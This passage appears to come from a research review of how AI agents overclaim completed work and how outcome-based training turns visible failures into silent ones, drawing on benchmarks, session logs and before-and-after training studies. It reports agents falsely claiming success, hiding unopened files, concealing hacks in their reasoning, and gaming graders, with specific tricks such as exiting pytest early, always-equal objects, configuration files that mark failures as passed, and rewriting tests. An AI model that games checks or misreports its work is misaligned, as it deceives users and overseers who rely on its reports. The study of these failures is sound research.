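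These claims mislead a user who relies on them, but none is necessarily a lie. To lie, an agent would have to represent the truth and assert something else. The log proves that the information was available to the model, but not that the model took it into account when it wrote the message. The two failures might have been buried in thousands of lines of output. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, therefore define overclaiming without reference to intent, as a final response that reports work the agent's own records show it did not do.

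### How often failed agents claim success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for false successes in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer service simulation. In each run, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and the run succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Eight recent model families produced the runs, of which 1,730 failed.

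Advani sorted the failed runs by their closing messages, using two lists of text patterns. One list matches claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or a refund of a stated amount. The other matches admissions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A run counts as a false success if its message matches only the first list, and as an honest failure if it matches only the second. The rest are ambiguous. The last column below can be calculated from the others.

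| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success, share of failures | Honest failure, share of failures | False successes per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | about 10 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | about 10 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | about 0.4 |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the system's state independently, which Advani suggests may discourage false claims. But this is true of only one domain, with 15 false successes, and its tasks also differ from those in the other domains. A customer will notice during the conversation if their phone still doesn't work, but may not notice a missing refund for weeks.

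The labels also don't show whether the agent's statement was false. An agent that moves a booking to the wrong day can truthfully write that the booking "has been changed". This is a silent failure, because the run fails and the customer may not notice, but the agent made its mistake when it changed the booking, and its message added no false claim. Advani's hand check of 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them, but it mainly supports the division into confident messages and admissions.

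False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to infer that an action must have worked, without checking the database.

Advani's second source, AppWorld, avoids the problem of wording. Coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and at the end they can write either "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani used only the two agent designs that ever wrote "fail". In 1,425 (75.8%) of their 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had reported success.

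This figure is weak evidence about current agents, because the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder. It also leaves out the two designs' 1,042 runs that stopped without recording a status, which are visible failures. If all of them failed, false successes made up about 49% of failures, close to the rates for airline and retail tasks.

### Files the agent never opened

Smyth and colleagues' test suite, OverclaimBench, measures whether agents opened every file they were asked to review, which is simpler than judging whether their work was right. The five tasks are a sprint plan based on a software team's backlog, a review of mathematical proofs, a security audit, an infrastructure review and a decision on whether to release a payments service. Each task's files fit into the memory of every model tested. The prompts put no pressure on the agent to finish and include a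 request to explain how it scoped its review.

The criterion is lenient, since a file counts as opened if the agent's tool output contained even one line unique to that file. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each agent's final report with the list of unopened files and decided whether the agent admitted leaving files unopened, did not mention it or claimed a complete review.

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 409 of these 774 incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have finished, and in another 213 it didn't mention that the review was incomplete, so 80.4% were misleading. The table shows the results for the eight proprietary models, as percentages of each model's runs.

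| Model | All files opened | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Complete review falsely claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |

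Each model completed 100 runs except Gemini, which refused the three code reviews and completed 40. The four open-weight models opened every file in 33% to 43% of runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 31% to 42%.

How the models compare depends heavily on whether omissions are counted. Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate of false claims in the table, but it didn't mention the gap in more than half of its runs. In total, 62% of its reports were misleading through either a false claim or an omission, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5. The omissions are hard to excuse as leaving out unwanted detail, since the prompts asked the agents about the scope of their review.

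Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, so they could check whether gaps in the reviews had consequences. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others, so the difference comes mostly from what they read, not from the claim itself.

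Runs in which the agent admitted a gap missed even more of the defects (76.8%). Many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. When the agent admitted a gap, users at least knew that the review was incomplete, so the failure was visible. An agent that opened every file could still fail silently, by truthfully reporting that it had done so while missing a defect.

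The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably lead agents to overclaim. Smyth and colleagues developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made them especially hard for Anthropic's models. The 67.9% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary requests. The finding that agents usually didn't disclose incomplete reviews is more robust because it held for all twelve models, although the rate varied widely between tasks.

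### Does the agent know?

An agent that delegates work can make a false report without lying. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional copies of a model that each take on part of the task. Delegation led the agents to open more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. If a subagent falsely claims to have read a folder, the main agent may repeat the claim without knowing it's false. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

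*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removes this uncertainty by showing the model the failure directly. Each of its 100 short tasks pairs a user's request with the output of a failed tool, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run. The model can't retry, so it can only answer. With no special instructions, six models claimed an unsupported success in 22.8% of responses and invented details in 28.3%. Telling the models to be transparent reduced the rate of unsupported success claims to 9.3%, and requiring a format with separate fields for status and evidence reduced it to 0.8%.

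False success rates differed sharply between kinds of prompt. For the three models that Zhu and colleagues tested first, the rate was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice that the model lacked the evidence to make. It was close to zero when the prompt was neutral, when the user was in a hurry, and when the user had stated the expected answer. The five kinds of prompt were equally common and these models averaged 28.5% overall, so the rate must have been about 57% for the fifth kind, which pressed the model to conceal the failure. The tasks were synthetic and differed between kinds of prompt, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

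OverclaimBench also tested two of those three models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. With no pressure from the user, 62 of Sonnet 5's 75 incomplete reviews and 74 of Terra's 82 were misleading. One likely reason for the difference is that an unopened file produces no error message. In Kraishan's experiment with faulty tools, agents noticed explicit errors much more often than wrong values, and an unopened file gives them even less to notice. If so, many false reports come from agents losing track of what they haven't done.

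Oversight can't be the whole explanation. Smyth and colleagues found that agents claimed a complete review about as often in runs where they had read less than a tenth of the material as in runs where they had read nearly all of it. An agent might overlook one file in fifty, but it's harder to see how it could overlook most of them. Even so, the agent may write "I reviewed every file" because finished reviews usually include such a sentence, without checking whether it's true.

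Some of Anthropic's findings come closer to evidence of lying because they compare a model's statements with what it appears to know. Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false. But Mythos was asked to make those false claims, and neither finding is specifically about reports of completed work.

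### When the grader reads the report

A reward from a model that reads the whole run can depend on what the agent wrote about its work, unlike a reward based only on tests.

Advani asked five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether agents in tau2-bench had completed their tasks. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 0.64 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving the judge the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, didn't improve on this. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but it needed labelled examples and did much worse when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks.

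The judges' score of at most 0.54 on AppWorld is much weaker evidence than Advani takes it to be. The judges had to decide whether the task was complete, and the right answer was "no" for all 200 runs in the test set (100 false successes and 100 honest failures). Even a judge that was always right could therefore score around 0.5.

In tau2-bench, three judges rated false successes as more complete than honest failures, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the agent had failed in both cases. If a developer used such a judge to assign the reward, an agent that couldn't do the task would earn more by claiming success than by admitting failure. This incentive is stronger than the one in the exam argument, where an agent that is certain to fail earns zero whether or not it admits failure.

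There are signs that training can exploit this. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learns to predict the output of an agent's tools. During development, it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the scores a judge gave it without making the predictions more accurate. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI's explanation deserves some weight because the company could see how it had trained the model, but an explanation after the fact is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the grader.

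Smyth and colleagues also suggest that agents could learn to make unwarranted claims even if the grader makes no mistakes. If training tasks are easy enough that agents always do the work they report, the reward never distinguishes doing the work from saying that it's done. An agent could learn to end every run by claiming completion, and nobody would notice the problem until the agent stopped early on a long or tedious task. This resembles the earlier case of an agent that learns to submit patches whether or not they are good. Smyth and colleagues tested neither of their explanations, and OverclaimBench alone can't distinguish them from the possibility that models simply copied the tone of human reports.

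### Reports from real projects

To measure how often such claims reach actual users, which benchmarks can't show, Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between developers and coding agents recorded mostly in early 2026. They sampled one work report from each of several hundred sessions and compared its claims with the log up to that point. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

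Reports usually contain several claims, so the rate per claim is lower than the rate per report. About one in five claims with a clear verdict were unfaithful (roughly 480 of 2,356), judging by the accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues publish for their automatic detector.

The analysis of what agents get wrong used a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories.

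| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent stated that a tool omits its completion message in trial runs, which was wrong. |
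| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new version healthy on the basis of a check of the old one. |

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. In the "Done" case, it had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. In another case, an agent ran a 19-millisecond test of a rebuilt plugin against a mock client and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

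An agent can even filter out evidence of an error before reading it. One agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting, but filtered the output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". It saw only that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and it reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. The filter would have hidden any message about this error from both the agent and a user reading the log.

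The 37% is not a rate of silent failure, because a wrong count of to-do files leaves the files intact and an unsupported claim may turn out to be true. The reports are also difficult to label, and one author labelled them while another verified the labels, which is weaker than two independent readings. The categories are biased in a different way, because they come only from claims that users noticed and challenged. The users were developers who had agreed to publish their sessions, and they worked almost entirely with Claude models.

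Model developers see far more sessions than outside researchers do, and some now check for false completion claims. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 include scores for such claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding sessions.

Other figures in these cards are easy to mistake for such a rate. Anthropic reports catching Opus 5 trying to get around restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That figure doesn't measure how often the model overstates its work, which it did in 36 of 100 runs of OverclaimBench. A model can also improve in general honesty and still often overstate its work. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what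 they want to hear), yet Sonnet 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 48 of its 100 runs.

### A growing share of complaints

Yang and colleagues call unfaithful reporting a growing concern, citing *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That paper covers 20,574 sessions from two collections, including SWE-chat. Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and classified 16,118 of them. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of episodes, and this share rose between February 2025 and April 2026.

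Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards may favour correct code and responses that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. If so, the rise would be evidence that training turns visible failures into silent ones, but their data support simpler explanations at least as well.

One possible explanation is that agents made fewer other mistakes, which would raise the share of false reports just as it raised agent A's silent share in the earlier example. The shares of faulty code and wrong diagnoses fell over the same period. Episodes also became less frequent, with the trend line falling by roughly 12 per 100 user messages over the fifteen months. That is a large drop, given that the average was 13 in code editors and 5 at the command line. Users may therefore run into fewer false reports than before, even though these make up more of their complaints.

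Another possible explanation is that developers changed how they use agents. Inaccurate reports made up 26.7% of episodes at the command line and 20.4% in editors, and command-line sessions became more common later in the period. That shift would raise the overall share of inaccurate reports even if the share in each setting stayed the same. When Tang and colleagues looked at each setting separately, the share still rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The shift probably also explains part of the fall in complaints, since complaints are rarer per message at the command line.

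Longer tasks could also contribute. Developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work at the command line, which gives the agent more to report and the developer less chance to watch. But the evidence on difficulty is mixed. Smyth and colleagues note that METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks, whereas in Advani's AppWorld sample, false successes made up a smaller share of failures on the hardest tasks (70.1%) than on the easiest (88.2%).

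Complaints also measure silent failure imperfectly, because these data don't capture false reports that nobody questions. If developers checked claims of completion more often, the share would go up even as more of the failures became visible. The sessions can't show what role training plays either, because one collection doesn't record which model the agent used, and in the other, Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses that have a model label.

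## Comparisons of agents before and after training

Researchers can find out how training changes an agent's failures by saving a copy of the model before training and giving both versions the same tasks. Twiss couldn't do this when comparing ChatGPT versions, but several groups have now done it with models they trained themselves.

Strictly measuring how often visible failures become silent ones requires following every task over repeated runs, which none of these comparisons did. Sometimes, though, the totals are enough to show that it happened. An agent's correct results, visible failures and silent failures add up to 100%, so if it gets almost everything wrong both before and after training, any increase in silent failures must have replaced visible ones.

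### Two easy tests as the reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the oldest of these experiments, and the only one that used people as the observers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually rewards a model according to a prediction of what people will approve. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train such a predictor. People who judged programs in a pilot study wrote roughly two simple tests for each one, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. Despite the paper's title, the programming experiment therefore used an outcome reward with a very weak check.

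Researchers trained Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small coding model, on APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements.

The students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs written after training, but the share that passed the full set of tests barely changed. The students' judgements were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%.

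That error rate also includes correct programs that the students rejected. A more useful figure covers only the problems that both versions of the model got wrong, where the share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose by 18.3 points. Similar students gave both versions' programs the same ten-minute check, so a net of about 18 in every 100 of these failures went from visible to silent. No other before-and-after study measures this conversion as directly.

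The students' feedback suggests this happened because the trained model wrote partly wrong programs that passed every test the students thought of. Its code was also harder to read than before training and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for.

Wen and colleagues found a similar result in reading comprehension, where, unlike in programming, they had human judgements to learn from. With a reward learned from judgements of this task, people accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%. With a reward learned from general chatbot preferences, they accepted 70.2%, up from 46.7%. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the substitute for human judgements used in the programming experiment.

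The programming result seems to conflict with that of Zhang, who also rewarded a small model for passing weak tests but found no increase in wrong code that passed them. One possible reason is that the tests were not equally weak. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose the two tests that the untrained model passed most often, whereas Zhang used all the original tests for much simpler exercises. Wen and colleagues can't show how much of the change came from the weak tests, because they didn't have a second copy like Zhang's, trained on stricter tests. Greater ability is an unlikely explanation, though, because it should have produced more correct programs.

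The model is small and dates from before coding agents were common. The visible failures were also wrong programs that a student caught within ten minutes, not crashes.

### Two graders for the same submission

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, graded each submission twice. The grader that set the reward was pytest, a standard program for running Python tests. It ran in the same process as the submitted code and loaded any files that the agent had written, which allowed three tricks:

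- ending the test process with a success code before it could record a failure
- returning an object that claims to equal everything, much as GPT-5 did in the Django task described earlier
- adding a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed

The strict grader loaded the solution in a separate process, called the function on the same test inputs and compared the outputs as text. None of the three tricks works against it, and training never used its results.

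Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of the tricks, passed pytest and failed the strict grader. This precaution is sensible because the strict grader might reject a correct answer for an unrelated reason.

Four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters were trained with GRPO on 1,461 hard programming-contest problems. In the version of the experiment where the prompt described the tricks, the share of submissions that passed pytest rose in all four models, while the share that passed the strict grader stayed near zero. Almost no programs were correct at any stage, so the totals are enough to show that the new passes must have replaced failures that pytest used to report, which made those failures silent to anyone relying on pytest.

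Some prompts asked the model to use the tricks, and others prohibited them. Prohibiting the tricks delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it.

Describing the tricks in the prompt makes the experiment rather artificial, so Hu and colleagues also tried a version whose prompt didn't mention them. The models had instead been trained earlier on invented documents about the test environment, much as a commercial model might be trained on real documentation. The pytest pass rate again rose above the strict pass rate in all four models, mostly because of the three tricks. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B tended to end the tests early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B tended to use the configuration file.

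The two Qwen models also sometimes passed the strict grader, but mainly by hard-coding the test answers. The strict grader can't detect this because it uses the same inputs as pytest, so its pass rate overstates how many programs were correct, and the count of hacks leaves out some silent failures.

How visible these hacks are depends heavily on what a reviewer reads. Someone who reads the program can easily spot a line of code that ends the test process, but reading the model's explanation would help much less. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the confirmed hacks with the written reasoning that accompanied them. The Qwen models left out the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases, and the Llama and Gemma models did so in nearly all, although nothing in the reward favoured concealment.

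The problems were also so hard that honest attempts almost never passed. As the earlier GRPO example showed, training reinforces a trick most when it is the only attempt in its group that passes. The experiment shows that conversion can happen on a large scale under these conditions, but not how often they arise in a developer's ordinary training tasks.

### Cheating in place of correct answers

*Countdown-Code* also compares the reward with an exact check that training never used. Here, a silent failure is an answer that passes the test file but doesn't solve the arithmetic puzzle. The models could solve many of the puzzles, so a new silent failure could replace either a visible failure or a correct answer.

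Some models seem to have stopped improving at the puzzles and turned to cheating, while others seem to have begun cheating on puzzles they had previously solved correctly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96.3% of the puzzles, so it solved at most 3.7% honestly. Losing correct answers is worse for users than visible errors becoming silent failures, because a fake solution replaces one that worked.

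The cheating rose during reinforcement learning, but how far or how fast depended on the share of the models' earlier training examples that showed cheating. One experiment varied this share while keeping the number of examples at 2,000. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a cheating rate of about 19% when 5% of the examples showed cheating, compared with roughly 45% to 52% when 10% or 20% did. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in every case, but took longer when fewer examples showed cheating.

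The examples also affected which trick a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, rewrote the test in nearly every case. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Locking the test file would prevent the model from rewriting the test but not from changing the target number.

On HumanEval, the flagged share of one model's passing solutions rose from 4% to 41%. These shares are close to the chance that a finished-looking result is wrong, but they don't show whether the model solved the problems with flagged solutions before training or failed them visibly.

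### When the agent can't edit the tests

The evidence so far comes from checks that a model could easily fool. Khursheed and colleagues also tested what happens with a better check. They had first taught two copies of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. One copy learned that the rules applied because its constitution said so, and the other learned that they served a particular value.

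They then trained both copies for 50 steps with reinforcement learning on SWE-smith, a collection of bug-fixing tasks in Python repositories. The grader restored the original tests and their configuration before running them, so an agent gained nothing by editing a test. For comparison, they also trained the same two copies on coding tasks where hacks earned reward. The table shows how often each copy passed the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks after training.

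| Training | Copy with assigned rules | Copy with rules based on a value |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, tests restored | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Tasks that reward hacks | 52% | 13% |

On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, the SWE-smith training lowered both copies' pass rates below their starting levels. No agent can pass an impossible task honestly, so the totals are again enough to show the change. This time it went in the opposite direction, from passes that hid a failure to visible failures. Some of those passes may have been harmless, though, as when an agent corrects a faulty test.

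The result on LiveCodeBench is less reassuring. The rate for the copy with assigned rules stayed at 0.5% (1 of 204 tasks), but the other copy's rate rose to 6.4% (13 of 204), half of what it reached after training on tasks that reward hacks. So the type of training made a much smaller difference for this copy than for the one with assigned rules, whose rates after the two types of training were 52% and 0.5%.

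This comparison comes closer than any other in studies of agents to changing only the check, but the tasks changed as well. Each copy also had only one SWE-smith run, so luck could explain much of the difference between them. Both copies had already learned a rule against gaming evaluations, and Khursheed and colleagues didn't train the original gpt-oss-20b on SWE-smith. Restoring the tests also doesn't prevent special-casing.

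### Fewer silent regressions?

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used a stricter reward and a far larger model. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with about a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The agent never saw the tests for the behaviour it had to add. On tasks that changed an existing repository, the reward was:

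reward = (share of tests for the new behaviour passed) × (1 if all tests of existing behaviour pass, otherwise 0)

An agent that passed 3 of 12 new tests scored 0.25, while one that passed all 12 but broke one of 100 old tests scored 0.

This reward gives credit for incomplete work, so an agent that passes 9 of 12 tests gets 0.75, while one that leaves the code alone and reports that it's stuck gets 0. That is a stronger incentive to submit something than an all-or-nothing reward provides. But Mehta and colleagues had a good reason for giving partial credit. If an agent solves a hard task in 10% of its attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 43% of the time, and the agent would learn nothing from those groups under an all-or-nothing reward.

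Mehta and colleagues found that the trained model did better than the original on all six benchmarks they tried. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing projects, it solved 49 of 113 tasks, compared with 30 before training. They also report fewer "silent regressions", in which the agent adds what the user wanted but breaks something else. One task was to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, without changing how they looked. The original model stopped the shifting partly by deleting two components, and judged the deletions harmless in its final review. The trained model listed what had to stay before editing anything, and kept the components.

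The examples all come from tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed, so they can't show that such regressions became rarer. If the trained model had started to break things on other tasks, the examples wouldn't include those cases. The original model also had few regressions to remove on DeepSWE, where only about 13 of its 83 failures broke any existing behaviour.

The totals also don't show whether silent failures rose or fell, if a silent failure is one where the patch looks finished to a user who doesn't have the hidden tests. About 49 of the original model's 83 failures passed at least 80% of the tests for the new feature, so at least those would probably have looked finished. The trained model failed 64 tasks. Silent failures could therefore have fallen from 83 to 64 or fewer, or risen from about 49 to 64. I find a fall more likely than these totals alone can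 justify.

Mehta and colleagues report failure statistics only for the original model. The same statistics for the trained model would show whether training turned visible errors into silent failures. All three researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and has a commercial interest in the result.

### Declining to answer

Training may teach a model to stop admitting that it is stuck, even when the check on its answers cannot be fooled. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) studied mathematics, where the reward depends on a known answer. They found that standard reinforcement learning could cut models' refusal rate by more than 80% on problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data reversed much of that drop. This suggests that the cause was training only on problems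 that had an answer, not reinforcement learning as such.

The finding fits the earlier example of an agent that learns to submit patches whether or not they are good. But the invented answers replaced correct responses, not visible errors, because declining is the correct response to an unanswerable problem. Still, a model needs much the same habit to admit that a solvable problem is too hard for it.

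*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Across 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable, models abstained 24% less often on average after being trained to reason. Reasoning training can also consist of imitating worked solutions, so this result is weaker evidence about outcome rewards. Both papers study single answers, not agents that work over many steps.

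Khursheed and colleagues also tested their coding agents on MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy. After the SWE-smith training, the rate of lying rose from 18.6% to 25.2% in the copy with assigned rules and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other. With one run per copy, these increases could be noise. If they are real, the same training made the agents less likely to game the impossible SWE-bench tasks but more likely to lie, so a fall in test gaming doesn't guarantee more honest reports.

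### Recovering from errors

Visible failures can also become rarer because agents learn to fix them. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this by putting Qwen3-4B into the same faulty situation before and after training it with GRPO on the final result of each run. In FrozenLake, a simple game in which the model moves across a grid, they created an error by making a move that led away from the goal. In a programming task, in which the model writes programs and revises them after seeing test results, they had a smaller model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests.

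| Task | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| Programming | 22.9% | 38.5% |

The trained model was better at recovering from errors but not at taking individual steps. When both versions continued from ordinary situations, the trained one took the better next step in only 46.8% of programming cases and 42.8% of FrozenLake cases. After an error, it did so in 67.3% and 65.7%, respectively.

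This resembles agent A in the earlier example, which solved tasks it used to fail visibly. It is good evidence that outcome training can remove visible failures without making them silent. But Zhu and colleagues don't report whether a model that still couldn't repair the program admitted it or submitted wrong code.

The benefit also depends on having enough turns to recover. When the programming agent could use only a quarter of its usual turns, the trained model solved 29.2% of problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 34.0% for the original. With all its turns, the trained model solved 59.0% and the original 48.3%. If training mainly teaches agents to respond to error messages and failed tests, it will help much less with mistakes that produce neither.

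Training can even make visible errors more common for a while. *EmbodyAgent* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to control a simulated robot arm by writing short Python programs. A run earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, minus 0.05 for each program that stopped with an error. Runs that failed almost immediately earned −0.2.

In rounds 11 to 20 of training, fewer than 5 of 100 test runs counted as runtime-error episodes. The number rose sharply from round 21 and stayed between 63 and 69 from round 24 to round 32, while successes fell from 40 to 34. By round 64, runtime-error episodes had fallen to 14 and successes had risen to 84.

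Dai and colleagues trace the surge to a feedback loop. An error message stays in the agent's history, where it influences the programs that follow. If the agent makes several errors and still succeeds, training reinforces everything it did in that run, including the programs that failed.

The penalty was too weak to prevent this, and the way GRPO compares attempts may be one reason. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds after three errors and the other seven fail without any errors, the successful attempt scores 0.85 instead of 1. But dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the difference, so the attempt gets the same advantage as an error-free success. The penalty matters more once several attempts in a group succeed, because those with fewer errors then score higher.

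A penalty for error messages could also teach an agent to suppress them, since exceptions that a program catches don't count as errors. That can't explain much of the improvement here, because only 16 of the 100 final test runs failed. The simulator also judged success by the state of the scene, which an agent can't change by hiding an exception.

The experiment is a counterexample to the idea that outcome training always makes errors less visible. But it provides little evidence about whether training turns visible errors into silent failures, because the check left almost no room for silent failures. The experiment was also run only once, and Dai and colleagues chose which round to report by its score on the same 100 test runs.

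### What separates the results

The studies differ most clearly in how easily an agent could fool the training check.

| Training check | Known way to fool it | Silent failures after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two easiest unit tests | Handle only easy inputs | More, as judged by people |
| Test file that the model can edit | Rewrite the test or the puzzle | More, in models that learned to cheat |
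| pytest, run together with the submitted code | End the tests early or alter the report | More, in all four models |
| SWE-smith tests, restored before grading | Special-casing | Fewer on one impossible benchmark, mixed on the other |
| Hidden tests, no reward after a regression | None reported | Not measured |
| Game result or unit tests | None reported | Not measured |
| State of a simulated scene | None reported | Not measured |

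Silent failures grew where the check was easy to fool, as the causal argument predicts. There is much less evidence that they don't grow under a sound check, because most of the studies with better checks didn't count them. Only Khursheed and colleagues applied the same measure after training with each kind of check, and one of their two copies still cheated somewhat more on LiveCodeBench after training with restored tests.

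Zhang's results, and the models in *Countdown-Code* that cheated only after seeing examples, suggest that a weak check isn't sufficient either. Hu and colleagues themselves supplied the knowledge of the tricks. The largest effects came from models that had a general trick available. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, these models also had almost no chance of solving the problems honestly.

The loss of abstention needs a separate explanation, because a mathematics grader with a known answer is hard to fool. In mathematics, whether an agent still abstains after training seems to depend mainly on whether the training included tasks where the right response is to stop. A developer could therefore fix every weakness in the tests and still produce an agent that rarely says it can't solve a task.

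No study has yet sorted a coding agent's results on real repositories into correct, visibly wrong and silently wrong both before and after training, with the same tasks and the same observer. Doing so with Zhang's design, in which a second copy of the agent trains on a stronger check, could measure how often visible errors become silent failures and test whether the weak check caused the change.

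Suppressed errors and false claims of completion have received even less attention. The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested give a little evidence about error handling, but none of the studies here compares an agent's final reports before and after training. Mehta and colleagues may already have the runs for a first comparison. They could sort the 83 failures of the original Kimi model and the 64 of the trained one by whether the agent admitted in its last message that something was missing.

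## Why silent failures cost more to find

When training turns a crash into a wrong result that looks finished, the task still fails, but the failure takes more work to deal with. A crash shows immediately which run failed, and often which line of code. To find a silent failure, someone has to review results that are mostly correct. Until they find it, the wrong result can keep causing damage, and later work may depend on it, which makes the cause harder to trace.

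### What a review costs

Suppose a user reviews every finished-looking result. Each review takes t minutes and catches a wrong result with probability q. If p is the chance that a finished-looking result is wrong, then:

review time per failure caught = t / (p × q)

The table applies this to agents A and B from the earlier example, assuming a review takes 15 minutes and catches 70% of wrong results.

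| | Before training | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished-looking results | 55 | 90 | 90 |
| Silent failures | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total review time | 13.75 hours | 22.5 hours | 22.5 hours |
| Silent failures caught | 10.5 | 10.5 | 21 |
| Silent failures that escape | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Review time per failure caught | 79 minutes | 129 minutes | 64 minutes |

Agent B does more harm in total than Agent A because twice as many of its failures are silent, but each one takes half as long to find. Agent A has as many silent failures as the untrained agent, but each takes 50 minutes longer to find because the user also has to review 35 more correct results. The user doesn't have to search for the ten visible failures that each trained agent still has.

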